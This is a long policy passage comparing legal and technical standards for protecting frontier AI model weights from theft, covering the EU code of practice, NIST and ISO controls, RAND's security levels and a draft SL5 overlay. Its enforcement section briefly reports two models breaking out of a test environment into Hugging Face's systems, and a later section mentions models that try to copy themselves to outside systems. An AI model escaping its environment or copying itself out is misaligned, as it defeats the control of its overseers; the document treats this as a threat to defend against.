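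The drafters removed the fixed goal but made the listed measures firmer. Under the third draft, a developer without a register of its model's copies could have replied that the register was only an example and that it met SL3 by other means. Under the final text, it has to show that it can account for every copy in some other way. But signatories no longer share a common minimum, so two companies with equally dangerous models can set different goals and each truthfully report that it has met its own.

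The loss also affects two-person approval, which the third draft did not list but RAND introduces at SL3. Under that draft, a developer that let one person copy the weights would have struggled to argue that its security was equivalent to SL3. Under the final code, the Commission cannot object on that basis.

In the statement that accompanied the final text, available in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters did not explain why they had dropped SL3. They mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not connect either to SL3. One plausible guess is that officials did not want compliance with EU law to depend on a report from one American institute, which had itself warned that its benchmarks were not a complete standard. Another is that companies objected to the cost. A third is that the treatment of state attackers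 may have been a problem, because signatories to the third draft were to work toward SL4 in some circumstances, even though an example elsewhere in the draft acknowledged that measures meeting SL4 "do not yet exist".

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model and obtain access to it under Article 92, require corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101, as Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

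The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far above the fines in Illinois.

The Commission has also set up ways to report providers. According to Gao, companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they think its provider has fallen short on cybersecurity, and people who work with a provider can report violations confidentially. Confidential reporting seems especially useful for weight security, because outsiders can rarely see how a company stores its weights.

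Staffing may be the tighter constraint. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the code's drafters had backed a proposal for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. A regulator that depends on companies' announcements could be equally slow to learn of a theft of model weights, although this incident was not one.

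### When a signatory misses a measure

In the American comparison, an administrator copies the weights alone and sells them. Suppose the developer had signed the code but never set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. It would have broken its promise unless it had achieved the same objective another way, for example by making such copying technically impossible.

Breaking the promise is not itself an offense under the AI Act. Article 101, as enacted, allows a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act or fails to cooperate with certain demands from the Commission, but it does not list failure to follow a code as a separate ground. The Commission would therefore have to show that the developer's security as a whole was not "adequate". The missing alerts would greatly help its case, since the developer had accepted alerts as a normal precaution and then suffered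 the kind of theft they were meant to catch. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

Before any theft, the Commission would have less evidence to act on. It might notice from the developer's report that the alerts were missing, and could then demand documents. If it evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated grounds for concern about systemic risk, it could ask the developer to implement specific measures. Refusing could lead to a fine. The Commission can therefore make a voluntary measure almost mandatory, but only for one company at a time and after considerable work.

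Following the code does not guarantee safety from enforcement either. Its opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". If the developer had implemented every listed measure and the administrator still stole the weights, the Commission could argue that an adequate system would also have required two-person approval. The developer would reply that it had followed the code in full, which would probably be a strong defense in practice. But the developer would have less certainty under the code than under a harmonized standard or an American statute that treats anyone who applies a named control as compliant.

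The Act therefore binds developers without incorporating a standard. It requires them to provide adequate security whether or not they sign the code. The code gives the most detailed account of what "adequate" might mean and binds developers only indirectly, because one that rejects it still has to persuade the Commission that its alternative is good enough.

A developer violates California's disclosure law if it departs from its published framework, whereas a signatory to the European code of practice can break a specific promise without automatically breaking the law. But vague promises that protect a developer in California would not help it in the EU, where it must provide adequate security whatever it has promised.

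## What general IT security standards require against weight theft

A law requiring developers to implement NIST SP 800-53 would probably not require two people to approve access to model weights. The catalog includes this control as AC-3(2), "dual authorization", but NIST left it out of all three of its baselines. A developer could follow the strictest baseline and still let one administrator copy the weights without a second person's approval.

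SP 800-171 and ISO/IEC 27001, the other general standards a legislator is likely to consider, don't require it either. These standards were written for offices, databases and government networks, rather than for a company whose most valuable asset is one very large file. Much of their content would still help protect that file, and a legislature that cites one of them needs to know which parts would.

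### How SP 800-53 works

NIST divides the catalog into 20 families of controls, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk management. The current release has 1,014 entries, according to the *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use. The total includes enhancements, which add to a basic control. For example, AC-3 requires a system to enforce the organization's rules about who can do what, and the enhancement AC-3(2) adds two-person approval for actions the organization selects.

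NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) explains how to choose which of the 1,014 controls to implement. An organization rates how much harm would follow if a system's information were leaked, altered or unavailable. The highest of these three ratings determines whether the system gets the low, moderate or high baseline. A developer would presumably rate a leak of its best model's weights as high, which would put the whole system in the high baseline even if an outage would do little harm. But the developer does the rating, so lawmakers who want the high baseline should require it explicitly.

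Even the high baseline contains little more than a third of the SP 800-53 catalog. Heuristiqs' *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022) counts 149 controls and enhancements in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate baseline and 370 in the high baseline. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* also lists 370 for the high baseline. According to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, a release in August 2025 added three entries to the catalog but did not change the baselines.

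After choosing a baseline, the organization tailors it. It can drop controls that do not apply to its systems, replace a control with another that gives comparable protection, and add controls from the rest of the catalog. NIST expects the organization to record its reasons and not to remove controls arbitrarily, but allows it to consider cost, schedule and performance. In one of NIST's examples, a small organization that cannot separate duties among its staff relies on more frequent audits, extra training or stricter background checks. A developer with a small team running its training cluster might justify the same substitution.

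A statute that requires NIST's high baseline would leave unclear whether a developer may tailor it. NIST tells organizations not to remove controls that they need to meet a legal requirement, which could mean that the developer must keep all 370 entries. But one of those entries is "Baseline Tailoring", so the developer could argue that the law requires it to tailor. A drafter can avoid this dispute by listing the controls that a developer may not drop.

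Many controls also contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. For instance, every baseline requires an organization to review its logs for suspicious activity at an interval it chooses. Once the organization fills in a blank, the value becomes part of the control. A law can also set the value, as NIST's guidance expressly recognizes.

For weight theft, the most important passage in the baselines document lists situations that the baselines do not address. These include insider threats and advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and patient attackers, often working for a state, who stay hidden in a network for a long time. NIST warns that an organization facing either will probably need additional controls, and frontier developers plausibly face both. The full catalog, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), does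 cover such attackers and lists foreign intelligence entities among the threats it is for. But a legislator who picks the high baseline because it sounds like the toughest option would get a set of controls that NIST itself considers incomplete against spies and dishonest employees.

### SP 800-171 and ISO/IEC 27001

SP 800-171 is for contractors and other outside organizations that hold sensitive but unclassified government data, such as technical drawings of military equipment. NIST started from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53 and kept mainly the controls that stop information from leaking. The 2024 revision has 97 requirements in 17 families, while the previous one had 110 in 14, so a law should specify which revision it means. Contractors have fewer choices than under SP 800-53 because there is only one list of requirements. The 2024 revision also has blanks, as SP 800-53 does, but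 the agency that owns the data can fill them in.

SP 800-171, the shorter list, has two drawbacks for protecting model weights. First, it applies to systems that handle the government's data, which would not ordinarily include weights that a company trained for its own business. A legislature would have to require developers to protect their weights as if they were government data. Second, the list has the limits of the moderate baseline, which does not require penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. NIST publishes a supplement for defending against advanced persistent threats, SP 800-172, which includes dual authorization, but a law that cites only SP 800-171 does not incorporate the supplement.

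The main body of ISO/IEC 27001 sets out a management process, and a company that claims to conform must complete every step, from deciding which parts of the business to cover to auditing itself. Annex A of the 2022 edition lists 93 controls (37 organizational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological). The company compares its chosen measures with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", which identifies the controls it needs and explains why it left out each of the others.

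Annex A's control on data leakage prevention may not protect model weights. A developer could exclude it on the ground that researchers move huge files all day and false alarms would hide real ones. An auditor might well accept that if the company's risk assessment supported it. The developer could instead include the control and buy software that scans outgoing email for customer records. That would be a normal way to implement it, but it would do nothing to stop someone from copying weights from a research cluster. Annex A gives each control only a sentence or two, and the detailed advice is in a companion document, ISO/IEC 27002, which companies do not have to follow.

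### Stolen credentials, insiders and suppliers

The table lists the main measures in each standard against three ways of losing the weights. It uses the high baseline for SP 800-53 and the 2024 revision of SP 800-171.

| Threat | SP 800-53 | SP 800-171 | ISO/IEC 27001, unless the company justifies an exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen administrator credentials | Multi-factor login, least privilege, logs of administrators' actions, monitoring for unusual account use | Multi-factor login, least privilege, logs of administrators' actions | Secure login, limits on administrators' rights, logging |
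| Insider with legitimate access | Screening, separation of duties, insider-threat training, monitoring of administrators, rules on portable drives | Screening, separation of duties, insider-threat training, rules on portable drives | Screening, segregation of duties, data leakage prevention, rules on storage media |
| Compromised supplier | Supply chain plan, supplier reviews, inspection of components, tamper protection | Supply chain plan, security requirements for suppliers | Security terms in contracts, supplier monitoring, rules for cloud services |

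The standards protect best against stolen credentials. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, so a thief with only the password cannot get in. SP 800-53 requires it for administrators in every baseline, including the low one, but ISO/IEC 27001 lets the company decide how strong its login should be.

A better-equipped thief takes over the administrator's laptop, waits for the administrator to log in, and uses the open session, so multi-factor login no longer helps much. Least privilege, the rule that people get only the access their jobs need, limits what the thief can reach if the company has applied it strictly. The high baseline also requires monitoring for atypical account use, but the company decides what counts as atypical. If the administrator's job involves copying large files every day, a thief copying model weights from the same account may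 look normal.

Insiders are harder to stop, because they don't have to break any of these barriers. All three standards call for a company to divide sensitive duties among different people, but the company decides which duties. It could have different people approve and pay invoices without dividing any duties that involve the weights. SP 800-53 has a control for a company-wide insider threat program, but NIST keeps it outside the baselines because it applies to the organization rather than to a particular system. A statute that required only "the high baseline" might therefore not require the program. The high baseline also lacks the enhancements on preventing exfiltration (moving data out without permission) and on detecting covert exfiltration in network traffic.

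The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) counts autonomous AI agents as insiders, as the European code of practice does for models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. Background checks and employee training don't help against such insiders, but access limits do, provided the company applies them to software accounts as strictly as to human ones.

A compromised supplier can do harm through staff who have access to the developer's systems, or through products that contain something malicious. Guo and Tomlinson give an example of the second from December 2022, when attackers inserted a malicious component called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, software that developers use to train models. They also describe attacks on firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. Malicious firmware can survive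 after the owner wipes the machine and replaces its disks.

NIST has a family of supply chain controls, and its high baseline requires a company to review its suppliers and inspect components. But it omits the provenance control, which would require the company to track where its components came from. No baseline includes the enhancements for checking the boot process or protecting boot firmware. ISO/IEC 27001 relies heavily on contracts with suppliers, which work best when the buyer can go elsewhere. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that few companies make the key AI hardware. A developer that depends on one chipmaker may therefore have to accept the security terms it is given.

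### How fast data may leave

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 8 trillion bits if the developer stores each parameter as a single byte. Dividing that number by the speed of an outgoing connection gives the time a thief needs to copy them.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
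| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days |

Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about three months at 1 megabit per second, so a lower limit gives the security team more time to notice a theft. The times are shorter if the developer stores the model more compactly or the thief uses several connections at once. Few other secrets can be protected by limiting transfer speed. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts, points out that nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation.

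None of the three standards would require the lower limit, or any limit. The closest requirement in SP 800-53 is SC-7(10), the control enhancement on exfiltration. As reproduced in Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Boundary Protection*, it requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to test whether it can happen, at an interval the organization chooses. It does not mention speed. NIST's commentary on the control, reproduced in Tenable's *SC 7(10)*, suggests looking for departures from the expected volume of traffic, but 100 megabits per second is only 1 percent of a 10-gigabit connection and could easily be mistaken for normal variation.

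Another enhancement, SC-31(2), limits bandwidth and leaves the number blank, but it applies only to covert channels, which leak data through something never meant to carry it, such as tiny variations in the timing of a computer's responses. It would not limit an ordinary internet connection. NIST left both enhancements out of its baselines. FedRAMP included SC-7(10), which addresses exfiltration, in its high baseline for cloud services, according to Cloudaware. This shows that an agency can build a more suitable list from the same catalog.

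SP 800-171 requires a company to monitor and control traffic at the edge of its network, and ISO/IEC 27001 includes a control on data leakage, but neither caps how fast data can leave. A developer could probably comply with all three standards while keeping its weights behind a 10-gigabit connection with no limit on outbound transfer speed.

The missing speed limit also affects the other blanks. If a company reviews its logs once a week, it may discover a 22-hour copying job days after the thief has finished. To ensure that a weekly review happens before the copying ends, the company would have to keep outgoing traffic below about 13 megabits per second. The baselines let the company choose each value separately and don't require it to check that the two work together.

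A law could set the rate limit, but the number would be hard to choose. Guo and Tomlinson write that gateways at some high-security AI data centers "can be rate-limited" but do not suggest a rate. A data center that only answers questions in text could manage with a low limit, since 1 megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens per second at around four bytes per token. Images and video would need far more bandwidth.

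Developers also have good reasons to move weights quickly. A company has to send a finished model to the data centers that will run it, and at 1 megabit per second that would also take 93 days. Some companies train one model across several sites, which must exchange data constantly over fast private links. A workable rule would probably cap traffic from the systems that hold the weights to outside networks and allow a separate, faster route that two people have to open. An agency could adjust the cap by regulation as models grow. The rule would also need strict limits on portable drives, since an employee can carry a terabyte out of the building on one.

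### The case for generic standards

A thief doesn't need sophisticated methods to steal model weights if ordinary ones work. Guo and Tomlinson find that faulty authentication, incomplete inventories of interfaces and poor configuration remain primary weaknesses of AI gateways, the servers that receive requests for a model. Administrators have struggled with these problems for decades, and the general standards cover them well. The unauthorized use of Mythos in 2026 reportedly came through a vendor's systems, another familiar weakness. Public evidence about attacks on frontier developers is too limited to say what share good basic security would stop, but a company that neglects basic security makes theft easy.

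General IT security standards also have the advantage of being familiar. Auditors already know how to check whether a company uses multi-factor login or reviews its suppliers, and many security staff have worked with these standards for years. If a legislature commissioned a new standard for model weights, it would have to wait for someone to write it and for auditors to learn it.

Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* reports the most favorable numbers. It estimates how well SP 800-53 covers each of 243 controls that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, wrote for AI systems. The estimates average 74.4 percent, with full coverage for 37 controls, substantial for 161, partial for 43 and weak for 2.

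This mapping is decent evidence that NIST's SP 800-53 catalog contains most of the needed controls, but little evidence of how well a company that "complies with SP 800-53" protects its weights. The percentages are expert judgments and don't come from testing whether the controls would stop an attack. The list covers AI security in general and includes items that almost any catalog would cover, such as having an audit policy. The comparison also uses the catalog itself, where dual authorization is available, rather than a baseline that a developer has tailored.

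Generic standards are also easier to extend than to replace. NIST describes its controls as "flexible and customizable" and lets communities with special needs write overlays, which add controls to a baseline and specify values it leaves open. NIST has produced an overlay for high-performance computing, the large systems that scientists use for simulations, and was developing others for AI (NIST, 2025).

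### The case that they do not fit

The Foundation for American Innovation examined several widely used standards, including all three discussed here, to find where their assumptions fail for a data center that one company uses only to train frontier models. Its main finding was that the standards were not designed for this purpose, though it considered many of their controls essential. It compared the documents with a typical design, so its findings do not show how often the gaps lead to theft.

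One gap is in monitoring traffic inside a training cluster. Ordinary network security concentrates on the border between a company and the internet, and on checkpoints between parts of the internal network. In a training cluster, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data, often through equipment where it cannot be inspected, and monitoring tools that work in an office may be unable to keep up. Responding to an alarm is also harder, because disconnecting the affected machines could stop an expensive training run. SP 800-53B warns of this kind of mismatch, stating that its baselines assume general-purpose systems and that some controls may not apply where that assumption is false.

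Training also creates many copies of the weights. In the largest AI data centers, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Developers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which they can resume. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and finds that existing standards do not do enough to control access to checkpoints. A company could guard the finished weights but leave a recent checkpoint, which may be nearly as capable, in ordinary storage.

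Researchers' need for access is a harder problem, because a better list of controls could not fix it. Researchers may need the weights to test a model, retrain it or study how it works. Least privilege limits people to the access their jobs require, so if 300 people need the weights for their jobs, all 300 can have them. Tighter rules would slow research, and tailoring lets a company take that into account when choosing controls. A law could require most researchers to work through an interface that lets them run experiments without copying the weights, but none of the three standards requires this.

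The limits of the baselines are clearest against state attackers. NIST left advanced persistent threats in general out of the baselines, and none of them includes its control on information leakage through electromagnetic signals. Spies can sometimes reconstruct data from the signals that equipment gives off. The Foundation for American Innovation says that current data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against this outside classified facilities. In 2025, Congress demanded that the strictest defense requirements resemble the protection of national security systems. That demand therefore goes well beyond the high baseline, which NIST wrote for other government systems.

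Finally, under both ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53, the company chooses what to protect, because it decides where one system ends and another begins. A legislature can remove this freedom by requiring companies to protect weights and checkpoints wherever they are, including on a supplier's machines.

NIST's own draft SP 800-239, published in July 2026, supports the critics on the central point. Guo, from NIST's computer security division, and Tomlinson, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the hardware, software, storage and access of AI data centers with those of high-performance computing systems and described the threats that follow from the differences. They concluded that AI data centers lack "established standards, guidelines, and best practices" of their own. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) had already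 found no AI equivalent of SP 800-53's detailed catalog.

The July version of SP 800-239 would be a poor choice for a legislature to incorporate. It was open for public comment until September 25, and it describes itself as groundwork for later guidelines. It recommends zero trust, which means checking every request, even those from inside the network, and human approval for critical actions. But its example of a critical action is putting a model into service, not copying its weights. It calls for protecting weights according to their sensitivity but doesn't define the sensitivity categories. And although it discusses insiders and suppliers as threats, it leaves personnel, supply chain and physical security to a separate project.

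Even the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and adding an overlay, so the two sides are closer than they seem. The evidence supports that approach better than citing any of the three standards alone. ISO/IEC 27001 can make managers take security seriously but lets them choose the measures, while SP 800-171 prescribes more of the measures but is designed for a lower level of risk. A law built on SP 800-53 could require the high baseline and add dual authorization for copying weights, exfiltration prevention with a regulator-set limit on transfer speed, provenance checks, firmware protection, and an insider threat program. That would still not guarantee protection against the most capable states, but a developer could no longer comply while leaving one administrator able to copy all the weights.

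## Security levels written for model weights

RAND sorted the attackers who might steal model weights into five groups, mainly by skill, staff, money and existing access, and defined a security level for each group. SP 800-53 instead gives a company a list of measures, and the company works out which ones it needs. A legislature that cited RAND's scale could say which attackers a developer must be able to stop, without having to guess which of SP 800-53's 1,014 controls would stop them.

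Two later projects adapt SP 800-53 itself to AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft overlay for the highest security level, where the attacker is one of the world's most capable states. NIST is writing overlays for a much wider range of AI systems.

### From amateurs to state spies

Each level on RAND's scale includes all the measures from the levels below it.

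| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that first appear there | Outside standards it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training | Lowest stage of CISA's model for zero trust |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews | NIST's framework for secure software development |
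| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, dishonest employees | Approval by more than one person, interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat program | SP 800-171 or equivalent, and later the top level of the Defense Department's contractor certification |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, attempts to steal the company's own weights | FedRAMP's high baseline |
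| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, supervision of everyone with access | Protection equivalent to US rules for top-secret intelligence |

A company meets much of SL1 by using modern devices and a reputable cloud provider. SL2 mostly requires applying basic security measures thoroughly, with no forgotten server or unencrypted channel. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. A law that required SL2 would therefore do little about an administrator who copies the weights and sells them.

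SL3 is aimed at that administrator. The company reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and the rest use the model through software that makes it hard to copy. The company also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, gives the team access to the design and code, and has it test what a dishonest employee could do.

At SL4, the company relies on hardware rather than software at the most important points. For example, a physical device caps the speed of outgoing data, so a hacker who takes over every computer inside still cannot raise the limit. The company also vets its investors. RAND includes FedRAMP's high baseline at this level, but only as one of several dozen items, which suggests it thinks a strict general standard falls far short of what is needed against state attackers.

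In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5, because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. It thought developers would probably need help from the national security community.

RAND's researchers assigned security measures to levels by asking experts to score how feasible each of the 38 methods of theft was for each group of attackers, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They placed a measure against a particular method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method, then adjusted the results in further consultations. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker groups but higher for state attackers. A legislature that chose SL3 would accept that developers may have no specific defense against those eight.

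The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. SL3 is therefore the highest level whose list of measures had close to a consensus behind it. An early draft of the EU's code of practice adopted SL3, but the final version dropped it.

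### Stopping a thief or installing a control

Each level combines a goal with a checklist, and a law could adopt either. The choice matters a great deal to whoever audits the company.

If a statute only requires a system that "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, an auditor could hire skilled testers to try to steal the weights. A successful theft would reveal a serious problem, but a failed attempt would show only that these testers could not do it with the time and money they had. That may be decent evidence of security at SL2, where the real attackers would not try much harder. It is very weak evidence at SL5, because no auditor can imitate the attacker Thiergart and colleagues describe, which is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

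Even an actual theft would not settle whether the developer had met the standard. A system that can "likely" stop criminals will sometimes fail, so the developer could argue that it met the standard and was unlucky. Similarly, RAND defines SL4 as stopping "most" standard operations by leading state groups. If a system stops 90 percent of such operations and faces ten of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent (assuming independent attempts). A legislature might reasonably consider that risk too high, since nobody can recall model weights once they have leaked.

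A checklist is much easier to enforce. An auditor can read the logs to see whether two people approved each copy, send data through the hardware limiter and measure the speed, or check whether staff take phones near the servers. But a company can install everything on the list and still lose the weights. RAND gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that has left a less secure copy somewhere else. Some of RAND's measures would also be harder to audit, such as whether the company puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals.

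RAND acknowledges that a flexible framework can leave a company insecure even though it followed the instructions, and that a prescriptive one can draw attention away from what that company needs. A statute could address both problems by making the prescriptive checklist a minimum and also requiring a test of whether the company meets the security goal. The statute would have to set the testers' budget, the length of the test and the access they start with. Otherwise a company could pass by hiring too few testers for too short a time.

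### An overlay for the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the SL5 Standard, belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center operators. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to.

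That plan explains the odd selection of controls in version 0.1, published in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. A chipmaker has to include security features before it sends the design for manufacture, so a developer that waits until the chips are on sale can no longer influence their design.

The draft covers 43 controls in 10 families. For nearly all of them, Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST's text from SP 800-53, add guidance for SL5, and fill in some of the blanks that NIST leaves to the organization. A separate chapter on buildings adapts the US government's specifications for rooms where officials handle highly sensitive intelligence.

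Under the draft, a developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Every computer on the network, including those in branch offices, is inside a "Red Zone", a physically hardened area with no wireless devices. The weights are in smaller networks called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single building and may run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed.

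Three of the controls show how much a law would gain by citing the draft, and what it would still have to add.

Thiergart and colleagues ask developers to apply two-person approval, control AC-3(2), especially to operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys. At least one of the people approving an operation on the weights must hold SenL-5, the highest of five staff clearances that the Task Force devised. Developers should enforce two-person approval technically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

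This is a clear improvement on the catalog, but the developer still defines which actions need approval. It could require two people to approve deleting the weights or changing their encryption keys, but argue that routine copying between its own machines needs no such approval. A statute could prevent this by stating that the control applies to every copy or transfer of the weights.

**Preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10).** Thiergart and colleagues extend NIST's control, which does not mention speed, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave each enclave. The limit should be low enough to make stealing the weights infeasible "within acceptable time scales", even if nobody notices the attempt. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media.

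The draft does not give a number for the speed or the time, and lists the threshold as an open question. For a one-terabyte model to take a year to copy, the developer would have to cap the connection at about 0.25 megabits per second. That is enough for roughly 8,000 tokens of text a second, or 100 AI agents each writing 80 tokens a second. A ten-terabyte model would take just as long to copy at ten times that speed. A law would therefore do better to set a minimum copying time and calculate the speed limit from the model's size. An auditor could check the limit by timing the transfer of a large file.

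The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to shrink the outputs, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. If the outputs are still too large, the developer needs a different control.

**Unescorted access, PE-2(3).** NIST lets an organization choose who may enter a facility without an escort. Here Thiergart and colleagues do specify who. Only people with a SenL-5 clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A SenL-5 holder must accompany everyone else the whole time, including suppliers and staff with the second-highest clearance.

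The rule is easy to audit from door records, but it could be very expensive. The Task Force describes SenL-5 as a clearance for people who look after the weights. But every computer on the isolated network has to be in a Red Zone, so an ordinary researcher would apparently need either that clearance or a constant escort to work at a desk. The company also grants the clearance after its own background checks, without the sources available to a government, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against foreign intelligence services.

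### Gaps in the first version

Implementing all 43 controls would not bring a developer to SL5. Thiergart and colleagues state that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary but leave them to later revisions. For example, the draft omits SP 800-53's control on multi-factor login for users, although even NIST's low baseline requires multi-factor login for administrators. A law that cited only version 0.1 would include detailed rules on shielded buildings but omit some basic controls.

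A later version of the SL5 Standard will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information. Impact Level 6 draws on the rules for selecting controls for national security systems. The finished standard could therefore be useful to the Secretary of Defense, whom Congress told to give the most sensitive AI systems protection similar to that of national security systems.

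The draft also depends heavily on other documents. For ten of the 43 controls, the guidance is mainly to follow SP 800-161, NIST's publication on supply chain risk. The details of staff vetting are in a separate Task Force document. Anyone incorporating the draft would have to decide whether those documents become law too.

Thiergart and colleagues ask whether the strict privacy laws in California and Illinois would let developers monitor employees as closely as they propose. Both states have also passed laws requiring large frontier developers to describe how they protect their weights. A state legislature might have to amend its privacy law before adopting the draft.

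Finally, the draft lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify the company's buildings, whereas officials certify buildings under the government rules that the draft adapts. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification as another open question, but a legislature can require an outside inspector without waiting for their answer.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

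NIST would be a more natural author for an overlay that lawmakers intend to cite. It announced a series in August 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. The name has already changed. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of September 29, 2026 told agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the project became COSIS. (A statute that had cited the overlays by title would already need a correction.)

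NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. It says the series may address model weights, among other components. But so far NIST has published controls only for the predictive AI overlay, which covers software that forecasts outcomes from past data.

NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of that overlay for a workshop in January. Its two examples are a system that predicts machinery breakdowns and one that screens job applicants. The outline assumes that the organization rates its AI system as moderate impact and has already implemented the moderate baseline of SP 800-53. That may be reasonable for a company that buys software to screen applicants, but a frontier developer would need to start higher, since even the high baseline does not fully address the threat from spies and dishonest employees.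 NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and may revise it.

The outline includes SC-7(10), the exfiltration control also found in the SL5 Standard, but NIST applies it to people who extract information about a model or its training data by using the application. NIST suggests that exfiltration may matter less during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it. For a frontier developer, nearly the opposite is true, because the finished weights and many nearly finished copies exist before any customer uses the model. The outline does not mention a limit on transfer speed.

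The outline also adds little that a regulator could enforce. NIST changes the requirement in none of the 11 sample controls and fills in a blank in only one, on vulnerability scanning. That control tells the organization to scan at deployment and after significant changes, but otherwise lets it choose the interval. The other ten get only extra discussion, some of it useful, such as the advice to give AI agents their own accounts and the minimum access they need. NIST has a longer list of controls it may add, including penetration testing and tracking where components come from. It describes this list as incomplete, but has not proposed two-person approval or an insider threat program.

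The overlay for AI developers is more likely to cover the theft of frontier weights. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a plan to match controls from SP 800-53 with two earlier NIST documents, one on secure development of generative AI and one on the misuse of powerful models. The first identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security. But NIST marks the plan "resources pending". NIST intended to publish drafts of its overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, but its project page listed neither when staff updated it on October 20.

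NIST's overlays do not yet cover the theft of frontier weights, though they might in a year or two. Even then they will be optional, because NIST tells organizations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. A law would therefore have to require organizations to follow them.

### How close developers are

Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues rate individual developers, so the evidence on where companies stood in 2026 is indirect. In 2024, many of the experts RAND interviewed understood that organizations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. This does not show that any frontier developer had adopted every measure at any level, and one missing measure can be enough for a thief to steal the weights.

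There is better evidence that no developer has reached SL5. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues found that the AI chips on sale did not meet their requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to keep other software out of their memory, while the draft would require the AI chip to control this itself. The threat models for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, which suggests that the companies take the goal seriously but doesn't show how secure their weights are now.

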